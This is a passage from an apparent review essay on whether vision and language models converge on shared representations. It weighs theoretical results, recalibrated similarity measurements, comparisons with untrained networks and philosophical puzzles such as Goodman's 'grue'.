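*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* gives reasons to doubt that PMI explains the alignment of real models. The PMI table may itself differ between datasets and modalities. The table covers billions of items, while a model's vectors have at most a few thousand entries, so the vectors can reproduce it only if it is highly compressible. There is no known evidence that it is. Many contrastive models, including CLIP, adjust a temperature setting during training, which changes the optimum. Huh and colleagues derive the result for contrastive learners, but most language models learn by predicting the next word.

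The paper proposes that models share a sparse structure of objects and attributes. Each object has a small number of attributes from a very large set, and a model's vector for the object is roughly a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute, plus noise. An object has the same attributes whatever the model, but the directions and weights depend on the model. The paper proves that if noise and interference between directions are small, the number of attributes two objects share nearly determines whether they are close neighbours, although the wider arrangement of objects may still differ between models.

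To test this, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of representations from text, image and multimodal models. A sparse autoencoder re-describes each vector using a few active features out of 16,384. The researchers compared nearest neighbours on captioned photographs and typically found more agreement between the sparse features than between the original vectors, particularly across modalities. In a separate test on single English words, language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than about rare ones, even when the comparison was limited to nouns, verbs or adjectives. Some disagreement about rare words may therefore come from a shortage of data.

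The proposal applies to more types of model than the PMI argument, but it has a similar gap. Higher scores for sparse features only partly support its assumption that an object's attributes are the same for every model. Even with the same attributes, two models could weight them differently. Both could represent a dog as tame, like a cat, and as a canine, like a wolf, while one groups it with pets and the other with canines.

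### When equal predictions force equal representations

Identifiability theorems show which features of a model's representation we could work out if we knew all of its predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) builds on one that covers many language models and image classifiers. Such a model assigns a vector f(x) to each input x and a vector g(y) to each possible answer y. The probability of an answer is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where the dot is the inner product. Suppose that two models have vectors with the same number of dimensions, use all of those dimensions, and give every answer the same probability on every input. Then f(x) = A f′(x) for some invertible matrix A, so each model's input vectors are a linear transformation of the other's.

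The theorem holds even if the two networks have quite different architectures in their earlier layers, but it applies only to the last layer. It also treats two layers as equivalent if they are invertible linear transformations of each other. Such a transformation can stretch some directions more than others, which can change which items are nearest neighbours. The layer that put the dog with the pets and the one that put it with the canines are related in this way, so the theorem treats them as equivalent. Even perfect agreement in predictions therefore does not guarantee a high mutual nearest-neighbour score.

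Real models also never agree perfectly, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that near agreement may not be enough. Suppose two models are each almost certain that a picture shows a dog. One gives most of the tiny remaining probability to "wolf" and the other gives it to "cat". Their predictions are almost identical, yet their vectors for dogs can have quite different neighbours. In a simulation, as the researchers made the models more confident, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of predictions differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the linear correlation between the models' vectors stayed at about 0.001, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

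Something similar can happen in training. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, using representation vectors of only two numbers. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one run, and between cars and horses in the other. The two models had almost the same test error, but the divergence between their predictions was above 1. The result therefore shows that equally good models can have different representations, but not that models with nearly identical predictions do. With so few dimensions, the network also had little room to place trucks near everything they resemble. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar predictions and representations, which offers some support for the capacity hypothesis.

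*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models are guaranteed to have similar representations if their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, are close, even if they are not identical. Ordinary training aims for closeness in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives only a very weak guarantee. If every answer has a probability of at least τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. For a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, τ can be no larger than 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. Good prediction alone therefore gives almost no assurance that two language models represent things similarly.

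For earlier layers, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, prove a result that does preserve distances approximately. If repeated training of a model leads to the same outputs, and the later layers distort distances only slightly, then the inner representations agree up to rotation, reflection and shifting, with a small error. Near neighbours would mostly remain neighbours. But the theorem compares reruns of one model, all trained to the optimum on unlimited data, so it has little bearing on whether a vision model and a language model would converge.

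The choice of objective also matters. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves, for an idealised world, that two common contrastive objectives lead to the same ordering of distances but to different geometries. If one learner has a squared distance D, the other has 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is the temperature. At t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. The same items are closest in both geometries, but the others are farther away by different amounts.

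These results bear on Quine's suggestion that experience leaves us a choice of scheme. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies this more abstractly, using machines that have hidden states, receive actions and produce observations with certain probabilities. Two such machines can behave identically without reducing to the same simplest machine, and Cifuentes shows that this can remain true even when we allow small errors. There is a single simplest machine if the current state, action and observation always determine the next state. There is also one, up to a change of coordinates, if the states are vectors and every step is linear. Successful prediction therefore leaves more or less choice of scheme depending on which forms of representation we allow.

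### From agreement to reality

Huh and colleagues prove that, under the conditions they assume, contrastive learners from different modalities converge on one statistic of what they observe. Photographs and captions break those conditions, because captions leave things out and the same scene can have many descriptions. The result may still hold approximately where the modalities carry much the same information, as the colour study suggests, but the proof does not estimate how quickly agreement declines as the modalities share less information.

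Even with a perfect fit, models could agree without being accurate. Nelson and colleagues distinguish statistical identifiability, where repeated training leads to the same representation, from structural identifiability, where that representation recovers the hidden factors that produced the data. They need further assumptions about how the world generates the data to get from the first to the second. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that models of different modalities share a robust geometry, but reject the conclusion that it captures a fundamental level of reality. It could instead reflect the human conditions under which all our data arises.

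Pointwise mutual information (PMI) illustrates the worry because it depends on which things people record together. If film-makers seldom put dogs and wolves in the same scene, the PMI of dog and wolf will be low in both the pictures and accurate captions of them. The image model and the text model will then both place the two animals far apart, however closely related they are.

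## Does the convergence survive stricter measurement?

Theories of convergence are meant to explain why alignment between models rises as they improve. Researchers dispute how much it rises, because a similarity score can increase for reasons unrelated to what the models represent. In 2026, four papers remeasured the alignment between vision and language models, largely with the same models and captioned pictures as Huh and colleagues, and reached four different conclusions.

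### How wide and deep models come to look alike

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić identify two distortions. One comes from a model's width, the number of entries in its vectors. Suppose two models assign random vectors to the same pictures. If the vectors have very many entries, any two of them are almost at right angles. Each model's kernel then has large numbers on the diagonal, where each picture is compared with itself, and comparatively small numbers everywhere else. The two kernels look nearly identical, although the models have nothing in common.

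CKA compares whole kernels, so it counts this as agreement. Gröger and colleagues show that CKA's chance level grows with d/n, where d is the width and n is the number of test items. For pure noise, it is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.16 for vectors of 200 entries, 0.5 for 1,024 entries and 0.89 for 8,192 entries, the greatest width in the original experiment. The effect is weaker for real vectors, which vary mostly along fewer directions. But larger models are usually wider, so their CKA can rise with size even if their representations are no more alike. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is safer because its chance level does not depend on width.

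The other distortion comes from depth, because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs that could match by chance, while two with 40 layers each have 1,600. Gröger and colleagues simulated models whose layers contained only random numbers, and the best CKA score was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so the two distortions often combine.

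### Comparing a score with shuffled pairs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both distortions by measuring what the same vectors would produce by chance. For pictures and captions, they do this as follows.

1. Compute the score in the usual way, for example as the highest CKA over all pairs of layers.
2. Leave the pictures in order and shuffle the captions, so that a picture of a dog may end up with a caption about a bridge. Apply the same shuffle to every layer of the language model.
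3. Recompute the whole statistic, including the search for the best pair of layers. Repeat this for many different shuffles.
4. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of all these scores exceed.
5. Subtract the threshold and rescale. If the original score is s, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. Perfect agreement still scores 1.

Repeating the search for the best layers in step 3 matters because, in the simulations, correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still favoured deep models.

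Calibration can make a trend vanish. In an invented example, a small language model has a CKA of 0.50 with a vision model, and its threshold is 0.40. A larger language model scores 0.60, and its threshold is 0.52. The raw score rises by a fifth, but the calibrated scores are 0.10/0.60 and 0.08/0.48, both 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues recalculated the original comparison, using 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it. For a measure based on rotating one model's vectors as closely as possible onto the other's, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Tests with video models gave the same pattern.

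Gröger and colleagues also checked whether the models place close neighbours at similar distances. They used a version of CKA that responds mainly to nearby items, and after calibration it showed no alignment. The models became more similar in which items they place near each other, but not in the distances between those items.

### The Aristotelian hypothesis

Based on this evidence, Gröger and colleagues propose the "Aristotelian" representation hypothesis, that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. They chose the name because Aristotle was Plato's student and wrote about relations in his *Categories*. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. Two models that agree on every distance must also agree on every neighbour, but they can agree on every neighbour without agreeing on every distance.

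If models agree only on which concepts are close to each other, their convergence is weaker evidence against plural conceptual schemes, because a scheme also includes the larger divisions that group those concepts. Similarly, two libraries could put the same books side by side but arrange their shelves differently, with law next to history in one and next to economics in the other. A reader who compared only neighboring books on each shelf would find the libraries identical.

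However, the evidence does not show that the larger arrangement fails to converge. A correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but not zero, and Gröger and colleagues claim only to have found little evidence of global convergence in the setting they studied. There is also a serious objection to the local half of their result, that their sense of "local" was rather broad.

### Larger comparison sets

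With 1,024 items and k = 10, an item's neighbours are the closest 1% of the set. In a small and varied collection of Wikipedia pictures, the ten nearest to a car might be the only other vehicles and one or two garages. Two models can produce the same neighbours because the collection contains no closer matches.

Koepke and colleagues tested this by keeping the original 1,024 picture–caption pairs as queries but searching for their nearest neighbours among up to 1 million pairs from Wikipedia and 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score with k = 10 fell from 0.135 with the original pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. This means that a picture and its caption went from sharing more than one of their ten nearest neighbours, on average, to sharing about one for every twelve queries. With k = 1, the score fell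 from 0.058 to 0.001, and most of the remaining matches in the largest sets were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove.

As the set grew, each model found closer neighbours, but the two models found different ones. In Koepke and colleagues' illustration, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car in any pose, and neither choice is a mistake.

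Koepke and colleagues also ran the test within each modality, to check whether any two models would do badly on it. With k = 1, two sizes of OpenLLaMA still scored between 0.59 and 0.62, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. These comparisons favor agreement, since models from the same family share a design and much of their training. But the scores for DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP, which were trained by different methods, also fell far less than those for images and text. Scores within a modality fell by half at most, compared with about fiftyfold across modalities.

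Poor captions do not explain the fall either. Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini model write new descriptions of about 500 words each for the million Wikipedia pictures. This raised the scores, but they still dropped as the set grew. The drop also remained when the researchers reselected the best layers for each set size, when they applied Gröger and colleagues' correction, and when they used other vision and language models. Tests comparing video and audio with text, using up to 100,000 items, gave similar results.

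Agreement does survive if k is always n/100, and the score then hardly changes as the set grows. At 1 million items, this means comparing each item's 10,000 nearest neighbours, which tests whether the models place it in the same broad region. Stronger language models still align better with DINOv2 at that setting, but the trend disappears when k is 10 for the same number of items.

This is why Koepke and colleagues interpret the surviving "local" agreement as coarse. Each neighbourhood in Gröger and colleagues' main test also covered about 1% of the items, so agreement on them may reflect little more than broad categories such as vehicles, buildings and animals. On this reading, the library comparison overstates the agreement, because the models agree on an item's broad category but not on which items are most similar to it.

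A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which for 15 million items is less than one in a million. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale, so a score this close to zero indicates partial agreement, not convergence. They are right about identical representations, but convergence only requires models to be getting closer. The stronger evidence against convergence is therefore that, at the finer scale, better language models were not noticeably closer to the vision model than worse ones.

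*From Plato to Aristotle*, an October 2026 reply to the other three papers, accepts the measurements but attributes the collapse at least partly to the change of scale. When k is fixed, adding items brings the nearest neighbours closer, so the test compares shorter distances. The researchers measured how fast the score falls on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned pictures. If agreement were pure chance, each doubling of the set would halve the score. A doubling cut the score by about a third for a vision model and a language model, about 14% for two vision models, and less than 1% for two runs of the same language model.

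Koepke and colleagues also say that a larger set makes the test finer, so these figures do not really conflict with their conclusion. The figures do show that the contrast between modalities is one of degree, because two vision models also lose agreement at short distances, though more slowly. A collapse at fixed k therefore shows that agreement between images and text falls faster than agreement between two vision models, but it does not prove that images and text have no fine structure in common.

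### Newer models and looser pairings

Koepke and colleagues found that alignment levels off among newer language models by testing how well the earlier trend predicted it. They fitted a straight line relating benchmark results to alignment with DINOv2 for the 19 language models from the earlier work, then used it to predict the alignment of 36 newer ones. On the four benchmarks where alignment had levelled off, the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average. On HellaSwag and a test of predicting Wikipedia text, it did somewhat better than the average, but only when alignment was measured by mutual nearest neighbours. With CKA or representational similarity analysis (RSA), it did no better than the average on any of the six benchmarks.

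Newer models departed from the line even without further training to follow instructions or to reason step by step. Such training, which many newer models have had, might have pulled their representations away from those of vision models, but it is not the whole explanation. A more important limitation is that Koepke and colleagues used the same four sizes of DINOv2 throughout, and they note that a fixed vision model can itself limit how far alignment rises. So the result suggests that progress in language models alone no longer brings them closer to DINOv2, but it doesn't show what would happen if language and vision models improved together.

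The results of another test by Koepke and colleagues reflect the measure more than the models. They dropped the one-to-one pairing that Huh and colleagues' proof assumes, using a dataset with up to 12 generated images for each caption and 11 generated captions for each image. The score with k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions.

Koepke and colleagues attribute this drop to a limitation of the nearest-neighbour score. If a caption has 12 images, the nearest neighbours of each image are mostly the other 11. The language model has only one copy of the caption, so its nearest neighbours must come from other captions. The lists then disagree even if both models arrange the scenes in the same way. Koepke and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the same vectors with CKA and RSA, both of which barely changed. The drop therefore should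 not count against the convergence hypothesis, although it does show how much the original scores depended on one-to-one pairing.

### How much images and text share on ImageNet

A score of 0.16 or 0.6 is hard to interpret unless we know what a good score would be. In their last set of experiments, Koepke and colleagues used the agreement between two vision models given the same pictures as a ceiling for agreement between vision and language. The pictures came from the thousand classes of ImageNet, and Gemini wrote descriptions of them at different lengths.

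Agreement between images and text reached 83–92% of the ceiling when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA. RSA ranks all pairs of items by distance in each model and measures how well the two rankings agree, weighting every pair equally. CKA gives most weight to the directions along which the vectors vary most. If the largest differences in both models are between, say, animals and machines, CKA will be high even if the models arrange the animals quite differently.

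Koepke and colleagues located the difference by reducing the vectors to their main directions of variation. With only the top three directions, RSA between a vision model and a language model was 0.75. Adding the remaining directions lowered it to 0.55, but lowered RSA between two vision models by only 0.02 and between two language models by even less. Noise would have reduced agreement within each modality too, so each modality must have a finer structure that its models reliably share and that models of the other modality do not match.

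Missing information in the captions could explain this. Longer descriptions again raised the scores, but the gains stopped at around 100 to 250 words, with the scores still well below the ceiling. This is some evidence that the models arrange the same information differently, but it is not conclusive. Even a very long description may leave out what a vision model relies on, such as exact shapes and textures. The researchers also averaged the language model's vectors over the whole text, which in a 500-word description may blur details the model recorded.

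The division into coarse agreement and fine disagreement is also less clean than Koepke and colleagues' summary suggests. When they tested fine structure by comparing pictures only with others of the same class, RSA between images and text reached 77–85% of the vision ceiling. When they tested coarse structure by replacing each class with its average, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By this measure, image-text agreement falls short of agreement between vision models by similar proportions within and between classes, and by more when all pairs have to fit into a single ranking. The results support partial agreement at several levels better than a sharp boundary between what is shared and what is not.

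Koepke and colleagues borrow a term from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that every organism lives in its own *Umwelt*, or perceptual world. A tick's world consists of heat gradients, and a bat's of echoes. Koepke and colleagues suggest that vision and language models have overlapping *Umwelten*. This view is closer to pluralism than to Platonism, but it leaves open whether the differences between the models' *Umwelten* amount to different conceptual schemes.

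### Does the larger arrangement converge after all?

The Aristotelian hypothesis relies on the finding that convergence survived calibration when measured by nearest neighbours, but mostly did not when measured by CKA. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that these measures differ in two ways. Nearest-neighbour measures are local, while CKA is global. Nearest-neighbour measures also record only which items go together, while CKA depends on numerical similarities. Either difference might explain the finding.

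To separate them, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. For dog, wolf, cat, goldfish and carp, it might link dog to wolf, dog to cat, goldfish to carp, and cat to goldfish. The link between cat and goldfish is long, but without it the mammals and the fish would not be connected. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models still shared more links than chance would predict, and the overlap generally grew with model size, much as it did for nearest neighbours.

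You and colleagues then tested whether the models also agreed on distances. They gave each shared link or shared neighbour less weight the more its length differed between the models. The weight is exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂|/τ), where d₁ and d₂ are the two lengths, scaled to be comparable, and τ here sets how much difference the test tolerates. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01.

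| Tolerance τ | Nearest neighbours: alignment kept | Spanning tree: alignment kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The two columns fall together, and alignment rose less with model size as the test became stricter. The same happened with 143 pairs of video and text models. These patterns are more informative than the lower scores themselves, which any stricter test must produce. You and colleagues conclude that models converge much more on which items are related, both locally and globally, than on how far apart those items are.

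The local part of this conclusion agrees with Gröger and colleagues. The global part is doubtful, because much of a spanning tree is local. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that, as long as no two distances are equal, the tree must link every item to its nearest neighbour. In the example with five animals, these are three of the four links, and only the one between cat and goldfish reflects the larger arrangement. In the real comparisons, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two models shared. The trees' other links overlapped more than chance would predict in nearly all pairs, but this overlap did not clearly increase with model size. So the spanning trees give some evidence that models share a larger arrangement, but hardly any that they are converging on one.

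The vision and language models rank many pairs differently by distance, so their disagreement about distances is more than a difference in scale. If one model's distances were a stretched version of the other's, both models would rank the pairs in the same order. *From Plato to Aristotle* tests for this by finding the best curve that turns one model's distances into the other's without changing their order. Such a curve explained at most about a tenth of one percent more of the mismatch than a straight line did.

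The October paper also questions whether calibration should have removed the trend in CKA. Its objection concerns step 3, the search for the best layers. Suppose that one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.60 and a chance level of 0.10, while another has a CKA of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.45. The reported score is 0.60, from the first pair. But after shuffling, the highest score usually comes from the second pair, so the threshold is about 0.45. The calibrated score is then 0.27, although the first pair, which actually agrees, would have scored 0.56 on its own. If a larger model has a wider-ranging layer with a chance level of 0.55, the calibrated score falls to 0.11, even if the first pair has not changed.

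The researchers tested this on four families of language models. They measured how consistently the best-layer CKA score rose or fell with model size, on a scale from −1 (it always falls as size increases) to 1 (it always rises).

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

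The trend disappeared or reversed in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. It survived in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. When the researchers fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

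Gröger and colleagues' procedure validly tests whether two models have any relationship beyond chance. It is less reliable for measuring whether that relationship grows with model size, because the correction it subtracts may come from layers other than the ones that agree.

The case for global convergence is still weak. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. For LLaMA-1, the trend also reversed unexpectedly when the researchers corrected each pair of layers before choosing the best one. The result also depends on how they prepared the vectors. Huh and colleagues had cut off extreme entries before comparing models. Without this step, the trends in the middle layers of BLOOMZ changed direction, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour reversal is a reason for caution about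 the Aristotelian hypothesis too, because that measure had seemed robust.

### What a shuffled baseline can rule out

Shuffling the captions changes only which caption goes with which picture, and leaves each model's vectors as they were. If the real pairing scores well above the shuffled ones, width, depth and luck cannot fully explain the score, and the models must be responding in related ways to the same items. All 204 pairs of models pass this test when similarity is measured by nearest neighbours, so some agreement between images and text is real.

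Even this test assumes that the items are interchangeable, as if any caption could equally well have belonged to any picture. But collections from the web often contain clusters, such as several pictures of the same town hall. Gröger and colleagues note that one should shuffle clustered data only in ways that keep the clusters intact.

More importantly, the test does not identify the cause of the agreement. Take the two pupils who hand in the same answers. If we compare the first pupil's answer to each question with the second pupil's answer to a different question, the match disappears. This shows that the original match was not an accident, but the match would also disappear if one pupil had copied from the other.

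The same is true of models. Two networks may place pictures of castles near pictures of cathedrals because the buildings are alike, because people photograph and describe them in similar ways, or because both networks learned from the same travel websites. In each case, shuffling removes the agreement, so the calibrated score is high. *From Plato to Aristotle* includes a short proof that, for two runs of the same kind of model, training on one shared sample of data can never lower their expected nearest-neighbour score or CKA compared with training on separate samples, and may raise them. Calibration would not remove that gain, because the gain comes from agreement about particular items rather than from chance.

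Koepke and colleagues say that broad agreement about categories is to be expected from overlapping internet data. Their experiments do not show that the overlap causes the agreement, but neither those experiments nor Gröger and colleagues' shuffles rule it out. To rule it out, researchers need a different kind of baseline, such as untrained networks with the same architecture, or models whose training data overlap as little as possible.

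## How much agreement comes from shared architecture and training methods?

Neural networks might agree because people build and train them alike. Such networks may process any input in similar ways, and their alignment would then survive every shuffling of captions but give us little information about the world. Similarly, two cameras of the same make may put the same purple fringe around every bright window. Someone who saw only their photographs could mistake the fringe for part of the scene, and more photographs would only strengthen that impression.

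### How shared design could produce agreement

Most language models and many vision models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer updates the vector for a word by adding a weighted average of information from other positions in the text, a step called attention. Before training, the weights in this average are typically close to equal. Two texts that share many words therefore tend to get similar vectors in any untrained transformer, whatever its random initial parameters. Transformers also normalise their vectors, rescaling them to a standard length, so models cannot differ by giving some inputs much longer vectors than others.

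The training objective determines which inputs a network is pushed to represent similarly. Ramidi and Scharp point out that contrastive objectives pull the vectors for matched examples together and spread the rest over the surface of a sphere, which may make separately trained models easier to map onto each other. Developers also choose which examples count as matched. Many contrastive vision models are trained to give similar vectors to two copies of a photograph with different cropping and colours, which pushes them all to ignore some differences in colour. Most language models share the objective of predicting the next word, which favours similar vectors for texts with similar continuations.

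Nearly all these networks also learn by some form of gradient descent. Ramidi and Scharp describe a proposal by Yu and colleagues that connects alignment with flat minima, broad regions in which many settings of the weights give almost the same error. Two training runs may end at different points in such a region and still have representations that a simple linear map can align.

Research habits could also make models alike. Laboratories reuse each other's architectures and training recipes, and they abandon designs that do badly on popular benchmarks. Abandoning those designs could make the surviving models similar even if no laboratory copied another. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 models and acknowledged that their collection favours systems suited to tasks people find useful. The collection may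 therefore not cover the full range of possible visual representations.

### Untrained vision models

The most direct way to test for the effects of architecture is to compare networks before they have learned anything, as Mahner and colleagues did in part of their study. They gave each model 22,248 photographs of objects from 1,854 categories and recorded the vectors from its second-to-last layer. They broke each model's table of similarities between photographs down into 50 dimensions. Each photograph has a weight of zero or more on every dimension. For example, food might have high weights on one dimension and round metallic things on another. Two photographs count as similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions.

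To find out which dimensions recur, the researchers paired each dimension of one model with a dimension of another and measured how closely the weights matched. A dimension's universality is its average match across all the other models, corrected for chance. A dimension that every model shared exactly would score 1. The highest score was 0.54, while repeated analyses of a single model typically agreed at 0.84.

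For comparison, the researchers ran the same analysis on untrained versions of 79 architectures, on the raw pixels of the photographs, and on random noise.

| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Mean universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | Trained networks | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Trained networks | 0.047 |
| Pixels | Trained networks | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained networks | 0.030 |
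| Untrained networks | Untrained networks | 0.223 |

Untrained networks agreed with each other about as much as trained networks did, so the amount of agreement between models is no evidence that they have learned anything. But the two groups agreed on different dimensions, since untrained networks scored only slightly above noise when compared with trained ones. If architecture alone produced the dimensions that trained networks share, the untrained networks should have had them too.

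The trained networks' dimensions also predicted human judgements better than the untrained networks' dimensions did. In a large experiment, people had looked at three pictures at a time and chosen the one least like the other two. Trained networks predicted the choice 43.8% of the time on average and untrained networks 35.2%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Trained networks also better predicted activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, with an average correlation of 0.355, against 0.162 for untrained ones.

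Architecture may still contribute to humanlike similarity. Among the untrained networks, those that shared more with the others predicted human choices better (a correlation of 0.67), though all of them performed close to chance. The macaque recordings showed no such relationship. Mahner and colleagues suggest that architecture and image statistics may together produce some shared dimensions that matter for human judgements.

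The agreement among trained vision models comes largely from training, and much of it concerns kinds of object. When people looked at the pictures with the highest weights on each dimension, they found a shared object or concept in 80% of the most universal dimensions, sometimes along with a shared appearance. They found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal ones. However, universality was unrelated to a model's size or its accuracy on ImageNet. If training moves all networks towards one representation, as Huh and colleagues propose, one would expect the more accurate networks to have moved further. Huh and colleagues did find more alignment among more competent vision models, but they measured alignment by nearest neighbours and used a broader test of competence.

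### Untrained language models

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) report a more surprising result for language models. They gave 14 models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and the avoidance of popular misconceptions. The average CKA between models was 0.864 when their weights were random, but only 0.612 when they were trained. Usama and Chang conclude that transformers start out very similar and that training drives them apart, the opposite of what we would expect from the Platonic representation hypothesis.

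The width effect could account for much of the first figure. Gröger and colleagues' formula for pure noise, d/(n + d), gives 0.79 for n = 800 problems and vectors of d = 3,000 entries, a plausible width for models of this size. This is an inference from the formula, and Usama and Chang do not report a corrected score. If training makes the vectors vary mostly along a few directions, it also lowers the CKA that models would reach by chance, which could explain part of the fall from 0.864 to 0.612.

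Usama and Chang also compared each problem's five nearest neighbours. The untrained models shared 59.2% of them on average, against 43.5% for the trained models. Vector width cannot explain this overlap, because chance would give less than 1% at any width. Sorting the problems by benchmark would not be enough to produce it either, since two models that picked neighbours at random from the 200 problems in the same benchmark would share only about 2.5%.

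A more likely explanation is that the untrained models respond to the wording of the problems. If attention roughly averages the words, problems with many words in common end up close together in every model. A simple count of shared words might then produce much the same neighbours. Usama and Chang do not include this baseline, which would serve the same purpose as raw pixels in the vision study. Without it, we can't tell how much of the agreement requires a transformer.

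Whether training drives models apart may also depend on which layers are compared. Elsewhere in the paper, the average CKA between trained models ranges from 0.830 to 0.897 depending on problem difficulty, and it reaches 0.944 in the middle layers. Usama and Chang do not reconcile these figures with 0.612. The 0.612 figure may include late layers, where they find much less alignment. If so, trained models could be more alike than untrained ones in the middle of the network and less alike near the output.

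Even if training reduces the total amount of agreement, it may replace one kind of agreement with another. Untrained models might represent two problems as similar because both contain the words "how many". Trained models might agree less often overall, but when they do, it might be because both problems require subtraction. The vision study could test for such a change because it compared the dimensions of untrained networks directly with those of trained ones. A similar test for language models would be more informative than the two CKA scores.

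In comparisons between networks and the brain, a simple property of the input can easily mislead. Some researchers had reported that untrained networks match the primary visual cortex (V1) at least as well as trained ones. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, traces one such result of his own to how he had prepared the data. The untrained network's lead shrank from 0.030 to 0.005 when he removed a pattern of brain activity common to all the pictures. With that pattern left in, the similarity tables for the network and V1 mostly reflected how strongly each picture activated them, which in V1 depends on the picture's contrast. In a second dataset, the untrained network led in only one of 28 analyses. When Leutenegger instead fitted a formula to predict brain activity, the trained network did better in both datasets, but a baseline that used only brightness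 and contrast did better still.

### Biases that act during training

An untrained network can show what an architecture does to inputs before learning, but not how the architecture affects learning. Testing untrained networks therefore can't settle whether trained models agree because they learned about the same world or because they share an architecture and training methods.

A network's architecture may likewise contain none of the final dimensions at the start and still make some of them much easier to learn than others. Gradient descent is also biased toward certain solutions, but this bias has no effect until training begins. In Ziyin and Chuang's linear networks, for example, the randomness of training selects the aligned solutions. A comparison with untrained networks would correctly show that this alignment arose through learning, but the data alone did not require it.

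So the low score of 0.047 counts against the idea that the shared visual dimensions are built in, but networks could still share a bias toward some of the representations that fit their data over others.

### Simplicity and Goodman's "grue"

The best-known candidate for such a shared preference is simplicity. Huh and colleagues include it among their three pressures towards convergence, and it would support their hypothesis if the simplest account of the data also best matched the world. A puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman gives a reason for doubt. In Ramidi and Scharp's version, an object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. Yet the two concepts lead to different predictions about emeralds first observed in 2050 or later, which will be blue if all emeralds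 are grue.

Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" does not make "green" the simpler concept, because with a different starting vocabulary the definition of "green" mentions a date instead. He introduced "bleen", which applies to blue things observed before 2050 and to green things not observed before then. Someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" can define "green" as "grue and observed before 2050, or bleen and not observed before 2050".

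Ramidi and Scharp use the grue puzzle to argue that our familiar categories may not be fundamental. The puzzle also applies to a network's simplicity bias. Suppose a network sorts newly found stones, all green or blue. One input is 1 for a green stone and 0 for a blue one, and another is 0 before 2050 and 1 from then on. The network can output "green" by copying the first input. To output "grue", it would have to copy that input before 2050 and reverse it from then on, which takes more units. If the first input were instead 1 for a grue stone and 0 for a bleen one, the network could output "grue" by copying it and would need the extra units for "green".

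If both networks learn from emeralds and sapphires found before 2050, they can reach perfect scores with exactly the same weights, but they will classify the first emerald of 2050 differently because their inputs are coded differently. If every laboratory used the second coding, all their networks would agree, but their agreement would be evidence about the coding rather than about emeralds. Real networks start with pixels or pieces of words, and their architectures make some combinations of these inputs easy to compute. Two networks with the same inputs and architecture may share a simplest solution that would not be simplest for a learner with different ones.

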